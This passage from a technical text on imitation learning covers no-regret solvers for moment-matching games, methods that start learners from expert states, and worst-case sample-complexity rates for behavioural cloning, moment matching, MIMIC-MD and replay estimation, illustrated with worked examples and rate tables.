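The guarantees for all three kinds of moment assume that a solver has found an approximate equilibrium of the matching game. The simplest solver lets learner and discriminator take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move, but it can go round in circles. Suppose an expert in a one-step task turns left 70% of the time and right otherwise. The learner turns left with probability p. The discriminator assigns a cost of x to turning left and −x to turning right, with x between −1/2 and 1/2, so the payoff is

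U = (2p − 1.4) x

If x is positive, the learner's best response is never to turn left. The discriminator then switches to x = −1/2, the learner always turns left, the discriminator switches back, and the cycle repeats. The learner's rate of left turns is not near 70% in any round, and it averages only 50% over the rounds.

### No-regret learning

The cycle stops if one player moves cautiously and takes all past rounds into account. Let z_i be that player's choice in round i and l_i its loss function. After M rounds, its regret is

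Regret(M) = Σ_i l_i(z_i) − min over z of Σ_i l_i(z)

Regret(M) is the player's total loss over M rounds minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if Regret(M)/M approaches zero for any sequence of losses, even one an opponent picks. For convex losses, gradient descent with small enough steps has this property. So does choosing, in each round, the option that minimises the total past loss plus a regularisation term. The average regret typically shrinks like 1/√M.

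Swamy and colleagues give two procedures in their 2021 framework, which differ in who moves cautiously. The primal procedure is:

1. A no-regret algorithm chooses the policy π_i, based on the functions f_1, …, f_{i−1} from earlier rounds.
2. The discriminator finds f_i, the worst-case function for π_i.
3. After M rounds, the solver returns the policy with the lowest payoff U(π_i, f_i).

The guarantee follows by the same argument as for DAeQuIL. Let δ be the learner's average regret. If Π contains the expert's policy, then

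(1/M) Σ_i U(π_i, f_i) ≤ min over π of (1/M) Σ_i U(π, f_i) + δ ≤ δ

The last step holds because the expert's policy has a payoff of zero against every f, so the policy the solver returns has a worst-case payoff of at most δ.

In the dual procedure, the discriminator is the cautious player:

1. A no-regret algorithm chooses the function f_i, based on the earlier policies.
2. The learner finds the policy π_i that minimises U(π, f_i) − α Ent(π), where Ent is the entropy and α its weight.
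3. After M rounds, the solver averages the functions f_i and returns the policy that minimises the same expression for that average.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and maximum margin planning are dual methods, while GAIL is primal.

### Getting a single policy from the dual

Without the entropy term, the learner's best response to any nonzero x is to turn left always or never. If the discriminator takes small gradient steps, x rises after each "always" round and falls after each "never" round, in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, so it stays near zero only if the learner chooses "always" in 70% of rounds. The average policy is therefore correct, but no individual policy is, and the learner keeps jumping between the two extremes. One could run the average by picking one of the M policies at random at the start of each episode, but storing them all is inconvenient.

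With entropy, the best response changes smoothly with x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^{2x/α})

For α = 0.1, x settles at about −0.042, where the learner turns left 70% of the time. But too much entropy biases the result. For α = 2, the learner turns left only 62% of the time even at x = −1/2, and more training will not help.

Swamy and colleagues prove a lemma that captures this trade-off. Suppose the solver finds a δ′-approximate equilibrium of the game with entropy. The policy's worst-case payoff in the original game is then at most

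Δ √(2δ′/α) + αT ( ln|A| + ln|S| )

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest action values. The second term is the bias from rewarding randomness. The first allows for the solver's error. Entropy makes the objective curved, so a policy that nearly minimises it must be close to the exact minimiser, but a small α makes the curve shallow and this argument weak.

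For a worst-case payoff of δ, they set α = δ / (2T(ln|A| + ln|S|)) and δ′ = δ²α/(32Δ²). With δ = 0.1, T = 100, 10 actions, 1,000 states and Δ = 1, α is about 0.00005 and δ′ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the average regret is 1/√M, reaching this δ′ takes more than 10¹⁵ rounds. Practitioners usually tune α by hand, and the formula is at most a rough guide.

The resulting theorem says that either procedure reaches a worst-case payoff of δ in a number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/δ, T, ln|S| and ln|A|. It assumes finitely many states and a policy class that contains every policy. It also assumes that the solver has a no-regret algorithm for one player and can compute the other's best response. (The short primal proof needs neither finite states nor entropy, but a no-regret algorithm over policies can be hard to get for reward moments.)

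### What a round can cost

The theorem is stated in terms of rounds, with each best response counted as a single step. But for reward moments, finding the learner's best response means solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of exploration with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible trajectories. A learner that matches reward moments has to choose among all of them, because early actions determine which later states it can reach. A learner that matches off-policy Q moments is given one node at each level and picks one of 10 actions there, so it considers only 200 options in total.

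In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) turned this example into a lower bound. Their expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at one leaf and 0 everywhere else, so only one path has a nonzero true reward. The standard primal and dual algorithms need on the order of |A|^T interactions to get within half of the best possible reward.

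This result concerns the standard algorithms, which use demonstrations to choose the reward and then ignore them when searching for a policy. Imitation itself is easy here. A single demonstration shows the right action at every node on the expert's path, so behavioral cloning would solve the problem immediately.

### Starting from the expert's states

The 2023 paper's remedy is to start the learner's practice episodes in states from the demonstrations, so the learner no longer has to discover how to reach good states. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

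Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) trains a separate policy for each step, from last to first. For step t, it does the following:

1. It places the learner in a state the expert visited at step t, takes a uniformly random action, and follows the policies already trained for later steps until the episode ends. It repeats this many times.
2. It weights the samples to represent each candidate policy for step t, and solves a one-step game. The discriminator picks the reward under which the expert's action leads to a much higher total than the candidate's, and the learner picks the policy for which this difference is smallest.
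3. It fixes that policy and moves to step t − 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the one-step error is at most ε after a number of interactions of order

log( |Π| |F_r| / δ ) · T³ |A|² / ε²

The tree with 10 actions and 20 steps has 10²⁰ candidate policies and as many candidate rewards. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression totals about 1.5 × 10¹¹ over all 20 steps. That is still huge, but it is almost a billion times smaller than 10²⁰ and grows polynomially with the horizon.

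Training 1,000 policies for a 1,000-step task is impractical, so the second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), trains one policy for all steps. Each round goes as follows:

1. NRMM picks a random step and an expert state from that step, takes a random action, and follows the current policy to the end. It repeats this to build a batch.
2. The discriminator compares whole trajectories of the learner and expert, and picks the reward on which they differ most.
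3. NRMM labels each sampled action with the total of this reward from that step onward, and adds the batch to the data from earlier rounds.
4. It fits the next policy to all the data, favouring actions with high totals and adding an entropy bonus.

The interaction bound for MMDP also applies to each round of NRMM, but the number of rounds depends on the problem. Instead of whole trajectories, the discriminator could compare only the partial episodes that start at expert states, but this gives noisier estimates. If rewards at different steps are independent with variance σ², comparing whole trajectories gives a variance of 2Tσ², while comparing partial episodes gives T(T − 1)σ². For T = 100, these variances are 200σ² and 9,900σ².

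### The quadratic error returns

Both algorithms measure error at the expert's states, so they lose the linear guarantee of reward matching. If ε̄ is the average error over steps for MMDP, or over rounds for NRMM, the best guarantee is

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε̄T²

CLIFF shows that this bound is tight up to a constant. The learner that falls with probability εT at the first step errs in only one of MMDP's T one-step games, so its average error is ε, but it loses about εT².

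This is the same rate as for cloning, which needs no simulator. But MMDP trains each policy by running the later ones, so it can distinguish mistakes that matter from those that don't. Consider a grid with three rows, where the agent can move up, move down or go straight at each step and must stay out of the bottom row. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose T = 100, and the policy already trained for step 2 moves down with probability 0.1, while all later policies go straight. Cloning goes straight at step 1, as the expert did, and loses 9.9 on average. MMDP moves up at step 1 instead. A slip at step 2 then only takes the agent back to the middle row, so it loses nothing.

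MMDP beats cloning here by moving up, which the expert never did. This works only if every plausible reward treats the top and middle rows the same. With a very large class of rewards, the discriminator would penalise the move.

FILTER starts some episodes from expert states and the rest from the usual start. If ε̄ is the error from expert states and ε_0 the error from the usual start, the gap is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and ε_0T. This guarantee is limited because Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

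FILTER was tested on three simulated walking robots and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, with ten runs per method. On the walking tasks, all methods had 25 demonstrations, and the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. FILTER learned faster than ordinary reward matching and outperformed cloning on four of the five tasks. For walking, starting half of the episodes from expert states worked best, perhaps because the robot also has to learn to accelerate from a standstill. In the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part, starting every episode from an expert state worked best.

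The maze results do not isolate the effect of the starting states, because the experimenters also pretrained the policy by cloning and drew about half of its training batches from the demonstrations. When Ren, Swamy and colleagues ran FILTER in the large mazes without mixing in demonstration data (*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), it earned no reward.

### Competing with the expert instead of the optimum

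A learner only needs to do at least as well as the expert under a discriminator's reward, even if a better response exists. In the left-or-right example, the best response to x = 1/2 is to never turn left, which has a cost of −0.5, while the expert's cost is 0.2. A learner that copied the expert in every round would solve the imitation problem despite being far from the best response.

Ren and colleagues prove this in general. Let f_i now be a reward that the discriminator chooses in round i, and write J(π, f_i) for the expected total of f_i under π. If the discriminator's average regret per step is δ_f, the average π̄ of the learner's policies satisfies

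J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ_i ( J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ) + T δ_f

The discriminator could have chosen the true reward, so the average gap under the true reward can exceed the average gap under the chosen rewards by at most Tδ_f. Any reinforcement learning method that performs at least as well as the expert on average under the chosen rewards is therefore sufficient, even if it cannot start from arbitrary states.

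Their first algorithm, HyPE, trains the learner's value function and policy on a mixture of its own data and the demonstrations. The demonstrations show the learner states and actions that lead to reward, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. The second, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture and trains the policy inside it. The designer controls this model and can easily start the learner from expert states.

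On simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER both learned faster than FILTER, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the real environment, while the other interactive methods used a million. In the large mazes, HyPE got further than earlier interactive methods but did worse than cloning unless it could also start from expert states. HyPER matched HyPE with expert starting states, using about a tenth of the real-environment steps and no special starting states in the real environment.

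Neither HyPE nor HyPER has as strong a guarantee as FILTER on the amount of interaction needed. The analysis of HyPE relies on strong assumptions about the value functions and the environment. HyPER's bound contains a term of order T²√ε_M, where ε_M is the model's average regret. For T = 100, ε_M would have to be well below 10⁻⁴ for the bound to be useful, so the case for HyPER is mostly experimental.

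### Expert states the learner cannot reach

Starting from expert states can also waste effort. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point and still be unable to reach that point. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the setting where Π does not contain the expert's policy. Without further assumptions, a polynomial number of interactions is not always enough in this setting, even if the learner can query the expert's action values.

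Their condition for avoiding this concerns how much the learner could improve at expert states. For any current policy and candidate reward, compare the best improvement that any action offers with the best improvement that a policy in Π can make. Let ε_Π be the largest difference between the two, averaged over expert states. With unlimited demonstrations, the gap of their algorithm, GUITAR, is then at most of order

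T ε_Π + T² ε + T √( ln|F_r| / M )

where ε is the error of the policy search and M the number of rounds. More practice reduces the second and third terms, but only a better policy class reduces the first.

GUITAR can also start episodes from other recorded data, such as a weaker robot's runs. The best starting states are those that the best policy in Π would visit. In one experiment, a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze, and GUITAR was the only interactive method that found another way. However, its starting states came from an optimal policy for the blocked maze, which a designer would not normally have. The result shows that reachable states are much more useful than unreachable ones, but it is weaker evidence of how well GUITAR works with the data people have.

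### Searching in a learned model

Later methods use a learned model to search only near behaviour that is already reasonable. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAILOR, which starts from a cloned diffusion policy. At each step, the policy generates a short plan, and SAILOR samples many small corrections to it. SAILOR simulates the corrected plans in the model and scores the results with a reward trained on the moment-matching loss, plus an estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The robot executes the first action of the best corrected plan, then plans again. SAILOR periodically retrains the cloned policy on the corrected actions, so the policy needs fewer corrections later.

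SAILOR outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations across 12 visual manipulation tasks, and the diffusion policies still did worse when given 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations. SAILOR also needed much less interaction than model-free inverse reinforcement learning. Since SAILOR only corrects an existing plan, it should help most when the cloned policy is nearly right.

A model is reliable only where it has data, and a cautious policy that avoids uncertain states never collects the data that would make them less uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a second policy, the explorer, to visit states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy could probably recover. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts, and the main policy acts for the rest. To judge whether a state is recoverable,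 the method simulates five steps of the main policy from that state and checks whether the discriminator's score returns to its usual level. One weakness of this test is that it relies on the model where the model is least certain. The paper reports consistent gains on walking, navigation and manipulation tasks.

### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

Cloning the expert first and starting the game from the cloned policy saves surprisingly little practice, and the policy often gets worse early in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the reward, which is still random when the game starts. The learner therefore begins by training a good policy on a meaningless objective.

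Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, gets an initial reward from the same cloning run, r_1(s, a) = log π_BC(a | s), where π_BC is the cloned policy. To see why this makes sense, suppose the expert maximises reward plus entropy, as in IQ-Learn. If V is the expert's value function with future entropy included, then

log π_E(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[ V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s_t)

When log π_E is summed over an episode, the value terms cancel except for −V(s_1), which has the same average for every policy. Replacing the true reward r with log π_E therefore shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount. The game uses only the differences between these totals, which stay the same, so the learner does not need to recover r.

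For problems with finitely many states, Xu and colleagues prove that the initial reward contributes an error of at most order

C |S| |A| T² / (MN)

up to logarithmic factors, after M rounds with N demonstrations. C is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the cloned policy and the expert visit a state. If the cloned policy ever reaches a state the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The toy car's cloned policy, which sometimes drifts onto the verge, is such a case. The theory is thus most reassuring when the cloned policy already stays close to the expert's path.

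On eight simulated control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier methods, including FILTER and HyPE. On four of the tasks, it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer interactions. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Each method had only three runs per task, but the comparison supports the explanation that the random reward was the main problem.

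### Signs that training has not converged

None of these methods can guarantee that a run with neural networks reaches an equilibrium. Some warning signs are easy to check:

- The measured difference between expert and learner keeps rising. Ren and colleagues observed this over the first 100,000 steps of primal training, where the discriminator kept finding new differences faster than the learner could remove old ones.
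- Successive policies behave very differently, although each does well against its own discriminator. If their average matches the expert, run the average or increase the entropy weight.
- A discriminator from an earlier round can still tell the current policy from the expert. The learner may be forgetting old corrections while it makes new ones, so it is worth saving a few discriminators to test this.
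- The learner does well from expert states but badly from the usual start, as can happen on CLIFF.
- With the discriminator frozen, further training still substantially reduces the learner's cost. The learner has not yet found a good response to that discriminator, so the policy search needs more time or better starting states.
- The match improves when the entropy weight is reduced. The solver may have converged, but to the solution of a game that rewards randomness too much.

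The last policy is often not the best, and the guarantees for primal methods apply to the best policy or the average. Policies are therefore worth saving throughout training and comparing on new episodes from the usual start, using demonstrations the discriminator has not seen.

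## Matching moments estimated from few demonstrations

A solver can find an exact equilibrium of the matching game and still return a poor policy, because it matches averages over N recorded trajectories, which differ from the expert's true moments by sampling error. If the estimated payoff is off by at most η, the earlier bound for reward moments guarantees only that the loss is at most 4ηT, even with a perfect solver. For a single function with values between −1/2 and 1/2, the average over 100 trajectories has a standard error of up to 0.05. With η = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 20 over 100 steps.

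Later work found that losses of this kind do occur, that cloning has a different kind of sampling error, and that a learner with a simulator can reduce both. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume rewards between 0 and 1.

### When matching reproduces an accident

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a two-state problem. An episode starts in state 1 with probability 0.9 and in state 2 with probability 0.1. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability. In state 2 the agent could instead choose to stay, but the expert never does. After the first step the agent remains wherever it is, earning 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. With T = 100, the expert earns 49.5 on average.

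Suppose that 45 of 100 demonstrations end up in state 1 and 55 in state 2. In 18% of data sets, 55 or more end up in state 2. Suppose also that ten of the demonstrations start in state 2, so the data contain ten examples of what the expert does there.

A learner that copies the expert reaches state 1 half the time, so it differs from the data by 5 percentage points at each of the last 99 steps. A learner that always stays in state 2 reaches state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which matches the data exactly at those steps. It differs only at the first step, where it takes the wrong action in a tenth of episodes. The total variation distance from the data, summed over the episode, is 4.95 for the first learner and 0.1 for the second. Moment matching therefore picks the second learner, which loses 4.95 on average by taking an action the expert never took.

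Averaged over all data sets of this size, the loss is about 1.6, because a tilt towards state 1 does no harm and a slight tilt towards state 2 makes the learner stay there only some of the time. With 10,000 demonstrations, a typical tilt towards state 2 is half a percentage point, which the learner reproduces by staying there a tenth of the time, losing 0.5. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the loss only tenfold. Cloning loses nothing in this problem as long as at least one demonstration starts in state 2.

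A smaller function class does not necessarily help. Even if the class contains only the true reward and its negative, when the sampled demonstrations happen to earn less than the expert does on average, the learner is penalized for earning more than they did. Syed and Schapire's nonnegative weights would remove that penalty.

### When cloning meets an unseen state

Suppose a driver meets a new random situation at every step. The right action earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one causes a crash, after which the driver earns nothing. Ten situations are rare, each with probability 1/1,000 at any step. The learner has 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each and stores a separate action for each combination of situation and step.

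At any given step, each rare situation is missing from the data with probability 0.37, so the cloned policy picks an action there with no demonstration to copy. With two actions, it crashes with probability 0.0018 per step and loses about 9 of the 100 available reward. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, to about 33.

A moment-matching learner with a simulator avoids almost all of this loss. In simulation, one of the two actions leads to a crash. No demonstration contains a crash, so the learner takes the other action.

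The quadratic growth depends on learning separate actions for each step. Every rare situation occurs about 100 times in the data as a whole, so a single policy for all steps would almost certainly have been trained on it. Foster and colleagues found that cloning avoids the quadratic loss when all steps share one policy.

### Worst-case rates

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) derives worst-case rates for problems with a finite number of states |S|. With N demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the chance that cloning meets an unseen state at a given step is at most of order |S|/N. The chance that it has met at least one by step t is therefore at most of order |S|t/N. If it earns no reward after that, the expected total loss over T steps is at most of order |S|T²/N.

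Without knowledge of the dynamics, no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert throughout N episodes of its own, because it can still later reach states it never saw during training.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove nearly the same rate for an expert who randomises, with an extra factor of log N. The rate is for the loss averaged over data sets. If an expert turns left 70% of the time, one sample may show 69% and another 71%. A learner that copies these frequencies does slightly worse than the expert in one case and slightly better in the other, and the differences cancel on average. For any single data set, the loss can still be of order 1/√N.

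The upper bound for moment matching over all bounded functions follows from the triangle inequality. The learner's state-action frequencies are at least as close to the data as the expert's true frequencies, so the learner is at most twice as far from the expert as the data are. The distance between the expert and the data is of order √(|S|/N) at each step, so the loss over T steps is at most of order T√(|S|/N). The two-state problem shows that a loss of order T/√N can occur. Rajaraman and colleagues had conjectured that ordinary matching was slower than necessary, because it ignores that the expert's action is known at every recorded state.

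Training a policy with each method and keeping the better one is not enough. If a coin flip decides whether the agent faces the two-state problem or one with unseen states, cloning fails on one of the two problems and matching fails on the other.

MIMIC-MD, the algorithm Rajaraman and colleagues propose for known dynamics, combines the two ideas. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies every action in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert takes each action in each state after passing through a state that the first half does not cover. It then chooses actions in the uncovered states to match these frequencies.

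This reduces the sampling error because only a small part of the expert's behaviour is left to estimate. With 10,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a frequency near 50% and 0.1 percentage points for a frequency of 1%. Trajectories that leave the covered states have a total probability of order |S|T/N. When this probability is spread over |S| states, the sampling error of their frequencies is of order √(|S| · |S|T/N · 1/N) = |S|√T/N per step, so the loss over T steps is of order |S|T^{3/2}/N. MIMIC-MD's loss is also at most of order T√(|S|/N), so its rate is the smaller of the two.

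The following table gives the three rates for T = 100, leaving out constants and the number of states.

| Demonstrations N | Cloning, T²/N | Moment matching, T/√N | MIMIC-MD, min(T^{3/2}/N, T/√N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Matching has a better rate than cloning until the number of demonstrations exceeds T². The number of states shifts these thresholds considerably. With 100 states and 10,000 demonstrations, the rates are 100 for cloning and 10 for both matching and MIMIC-MD, so MIMIC-MD has no advantage until N exceeds |S|T. With images or joint angles, hardly any state occurs twice, so the number of states is useless as a measure of complexity and another measure has to replace it.

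Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) proved that the factor T^{3/2} is the best possible for known dynamics when there are at least three states. They also showed that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time, although its objective looks like a polynomial of degree T in the policy. A learner can do better if it can assume that the expert is optimal for the true reward. In problems with three states and a reward only at the end, the loss is then of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors and does not grow with the horizon.

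### Replay estimation

Replay estimation extends MIMIC-MD to problems where states rarely repeat. It produces a better estimate of the expert's moments, which any reward-matching algorithm can then use in place of the raw averages. The procedure of Swamy and colleagues has these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Clone the expert from the first half.
3. From the same half, build a membership oracle M(s, t). It gives a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the clone probably knows what the expert would do in state s at step t.
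4. Run the clone many times in the simulator.
5. Give step t of every trajectory the weight W_t = M(s_1, 1) · M(s_2, 2) · … · M(s_t, t).
6. Estimate the expert's total for each function f by adding two averages:

Ê(f) = avg over replays of Σ_t W_t f(s_t, a_t) + avg over held-out demonstrations of Σ_t (1 − W_t) f(s_t, a_t)

7. Match these estimates instead of the averages in the demonstrations.

Simulated trajectories are easy to generate in large numbers, so the first average has little sampling error. In the two-state problem, 100,000 replays of the clone estimate the share of episodes in state 1 to within about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 5 percentage points for the 100 demonstrations. This nearly eliminates the accidental tilt and the learner's incentive to stay in state 2.

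The second average covers situations where the clone is unreliable. It requires held-out data because trajectories in the first half cannot visit states missing from that half.

The weight W is the product of M over all earlier steps because the clone may have reached a familiar state after a mistake, in which case it arrives there more or less often than the expert would. But the product shrinks quickly. If M is 0.99 at every step, W is only 0.37 after 100 steps.

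With enough replays, and if Π contains the expert's policy and F the true reward, the loss is at most of the order of two terms plus a small remainder. Let e be the clone's action error on the expert's states, averaged over steps and weighted by M. Let u be the average of 1 − M on those states. Leaving out logarithms, the terms are

T² e and T^{3/2} √(u / N)

If the oracle marks the clone as reliable everywhere, u is zero and the quadratic loss of cloning remains. Marking it as unreliable everywhere makes e zero and leaves the sampling error of ordinary matching.

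Failing to flag steps where the clone is wrong is much worse than flagging too many steps. Take T = 100 and N = 10,000, and suppose that the clone is wrong on 0.1% of the expert's steps. If the oracle flags exactly these steps, the second term is about 0.3. If it flags five times as many, the term rises to only 0.7. But if it flags none of the wrong steps, the first term is 10. A designer who is unsure where to set the threshold should therefore err toward flagging too many steps.

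For parameterised policies, Swamy and colleagues analyse an oracle under which the clone is used only where its top-ranked action leads the second by a clear margin. Under their conditions, the replay estimation bound is on the order of the matching bound times √(cloning bound / T). With T = 100 and both the matching and cloning bounds equal to 1, this gives 1 × √(1/100) = 0.1, as in the table.

The main condition is that the clone's parameters are close to the expert's, which is a stronger requirement than accurate prediction. If the recorded states differ from one another in only one variable, a linear clone can predict every recorded action and still have arbitrary weights on the other variables. Its margins are then meaningless in states where those variables change.

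### Experiments and unreliable oracles

For continuous actions, Swamy and colleagues use the oracle M = σ((μ − d)/β). Here d estimates the distance between the clone's action and the expert's, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the designer sets the threshold μ and the scale β. They tested four choices of d:

- the true distance, which requires an expert to query and serves as an ideal for comparison
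- the disagreement between the clone and a second network that learned to imitate the clone on the expert's states
- the variance among several clones with different initial weights
- the largest disagreement between any two of those clones

The experiments used simulated walking robots, with episodes of about 1,000 steps and at most 20 demonstrations and 100 replays. The baseline was a stronger variant of GAIL that used an IPM, gradient penalties and a more efficient policy optimiser. With 12 demonstrations, replay estimation nearly matched the expert with all four oracles, while the baseline made little progress. Replay estimation also beat the baseline when the experimenters added random noise to the dynamics. When they instead slightly perturbed the robot's initial velocity, both methods beat cloning. The oracle based on the largest disagreement between clones matched the ideal oracle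 most closely.

After publication, the team tuned the baseline further, fixed bugs in their own method and updated the results for the noisy tasks. The baseline's scores rose and those of replay estimation fell, but a significant difference remained.

The worst-case rates do not explain this success. For T = 1,000 and N = 12, T^{3/2}/N is about 2,600 and T/√N is about 290, so the bounds guarantee no improvement over ordinary matching. One of the tasks was also nearly deterministic, whereas the two-state problem depends on random transitions. Swamy and colleagues suggest that random initial states leave enough noise for replays to smooth out. The experiments are good evidence that the technique can help with very few demonstrations, but they do not test the T^{3/2}/N rate.

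The practical oracles can fail without the designer noticing. Clones that share an architecture and a data set can agree on the same wrong action, which makes every measure of disagreement small. The experiments based the weight on the average distance so far, which is numerically more stable than a product of weights, but one disastrous action barely changes an average over 1,000 steps. The designer must also tune μ and β, which is awkward without a reward. A few expert labels at states the clone reached would provide a direct check.

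### Inverse reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood

Entropy changes the statistical problem. Let J*(r) be the highest expected total of reward r plus α times entropy that any policy can achieve. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of this optimum:

minimise over r: J*(r) − (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t r(s_t^i, a_t^i)

where i runs over the demonstrations. The learner then uses the policy π_r that attains J*(r). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with choosing r so that π_r makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible.

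Let V_t be the value function of π_r with future entropy included. By the same identity that CoPT-AIL uses, α log π_r(a_t | s_t) equals r(s_t, a_t) plus the expected value of the next state minus V_t(s_t). Summing over a trajectory and rearranging gives

−α Σ_t log π_r(a_t | s_t) = J*(r) − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + Σ_t ( V_t(s_t) − E[ V_t(s_t) | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1} ] )

For t = 1, the expectation is over starting states. The left side is the log loss times α. The first two terms on the right are the loss in inverse reinforcement learning. The last sum measures luck, or how much better the states were than expected from the previous state and action.

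Luck averages to zero over the expert's true distribution, so with unlimited data the two methods minimise the same function up to the factor α. With finite data they still agree if the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise they differ by the average luck in the sample. This kind of error arose in the two-state problem, where 55 unlucky demonstrations made a bad action look like a good match. Maximum likelihood corrects for luck and scores only the expert's choices.

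The correction makes the optimisation problem harder. The original problem is convex in r, but the maximum likelihood version generally is not when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm has both the statistical and computational advantages.

### Why the error can shrink like 1/N

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards linear in d features, two errors of inverse reinforcement learning with entropy shrink at a rate of order 1/N. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution of trajectories to the learner's, minus the smallest divergence that any reward in the class achieves. The second is the squared error in the reward weights. For this second error, a lower bound shows that no method can achieve a better rate in the deterministic case, apart from logarithmic factors.

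The proof uses the curvature of the true loss, which is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Sampling error changes the average feature totals by an amount Δ of order 1/√N, which adds the linear term −w · Δ to the loss. With a single weight and curvature h, this moves the minimum by Δ/h, and the true loss at the new minimum is Δ²/(2h) above its lowest value. Since Δ is of order 1/√N, this excess loss is of order 1/N. Random transitions don't change the rate, but they increase the constant because they add to the variance of the feature totals.

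This is consistent with the lower bound of order T/√N for matching, because that bound concerns lost reward. Like GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence, the KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small error, while the lost reward shrinks only in proportion to the error. Suppose an expert in a one-step task turns left 70% of the time, and the learner estimates 70.5% from 10,000 demonstrations. The KL divergence is about 0.00006, but if turning right earns a reward of 1 and turning left earns 0, the learner's expected reward is 0.005 lower than the expert's.

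Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the imitation gap at a rate of 1/√N in the number of demonstrations N when the true reward is in the class. Their bound also includes a bias from entropy, which can be as large as αT ln|A|. For α = 0.01, T = 100 steps and |A| = 10 actions, that is 2.3. If all the actions the expert takes in a state are equally good, a divergence bound gives a gap of order 1/N, because taking those actions with the wrong frequencies doesn't reduce the return.

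The fast rate holds only if the learner knows the dynamics and N exceeds a threshold that grows as α shrinks. The paper contains no experiments. Its analysis covers experts who are not optimal for any reward in the class, but part of the divergence then remains however much data there is.

### Penalties on both players

Zhou and colleagues do not assume the dynamics are known. Their algorithm interacts with the environment for K episodes, and they add curvature to both players' objectives. The reward player is penalised in proportion to the squared reward, averaged over states and actions from both expert and learner. The policy player is penalised for KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, which may be learned by behavioural cloning.

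In each round, the algorithm estimates action values from all its past episodes, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. To get the new policy, it multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential function of these values. It then runs the new policy for one episode and adjusts the reward slightly to better separate that episode from the demonstrations.

In the left-or-right example, without the reward penalty, rewards between −1 and 1 can turn the difference of half a percentage point into a payoff of 0.01. The penalty subtracts half the average squared reward from the reward player's payoff. The payoff is then proportional to the square of the difference, as with the toy car's quadratic penalty on costs, and comes to about 0.00006. Small sampling errors therefore have much less influence on training.

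The rate of order 1/K + 1/N applies to the saddle-point gap with penalties included, which is the sum of what each player could still gain by switching strategy. It holds for experts who randomise and for fixed penalties. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not imply the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap, because the penalties change which policy is best.

Weakening the penalties reduces this bias but increases the constants in the bound, which contain the inverse of each penalty weight. Suppose a penalty of weight λ gives a bias of λ and a sampling error of 1/(λN). Their sum is smallest at λ = 1/√N, where it equals 2/√N, so the fast rate is lost if the goal is to match the expert's reward exactly. The penalties are still useful if the designer wants a policy close to the reference anyway, or if they make training more stable.

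The following table lists the rates without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate policy for each step | Finitely many states, deterministic expert | Imitation gap | \|S\|T²/N |
| Cloning with log loss, one policy for all steps | Deterministic expert in a finite class Π | Imitation gap | T log\|Π\|/N |
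| Empirical moment matching | Finitely many states, deterministic expert, known dynamics | Imitation gap | T√(\|S\|/N) |
| MIMIC-MD and replay estimation | Same as for empirical moment matching | Imitation gap | min(\|S\|T^{3/2}/N, T√(\|S\|/N)) |
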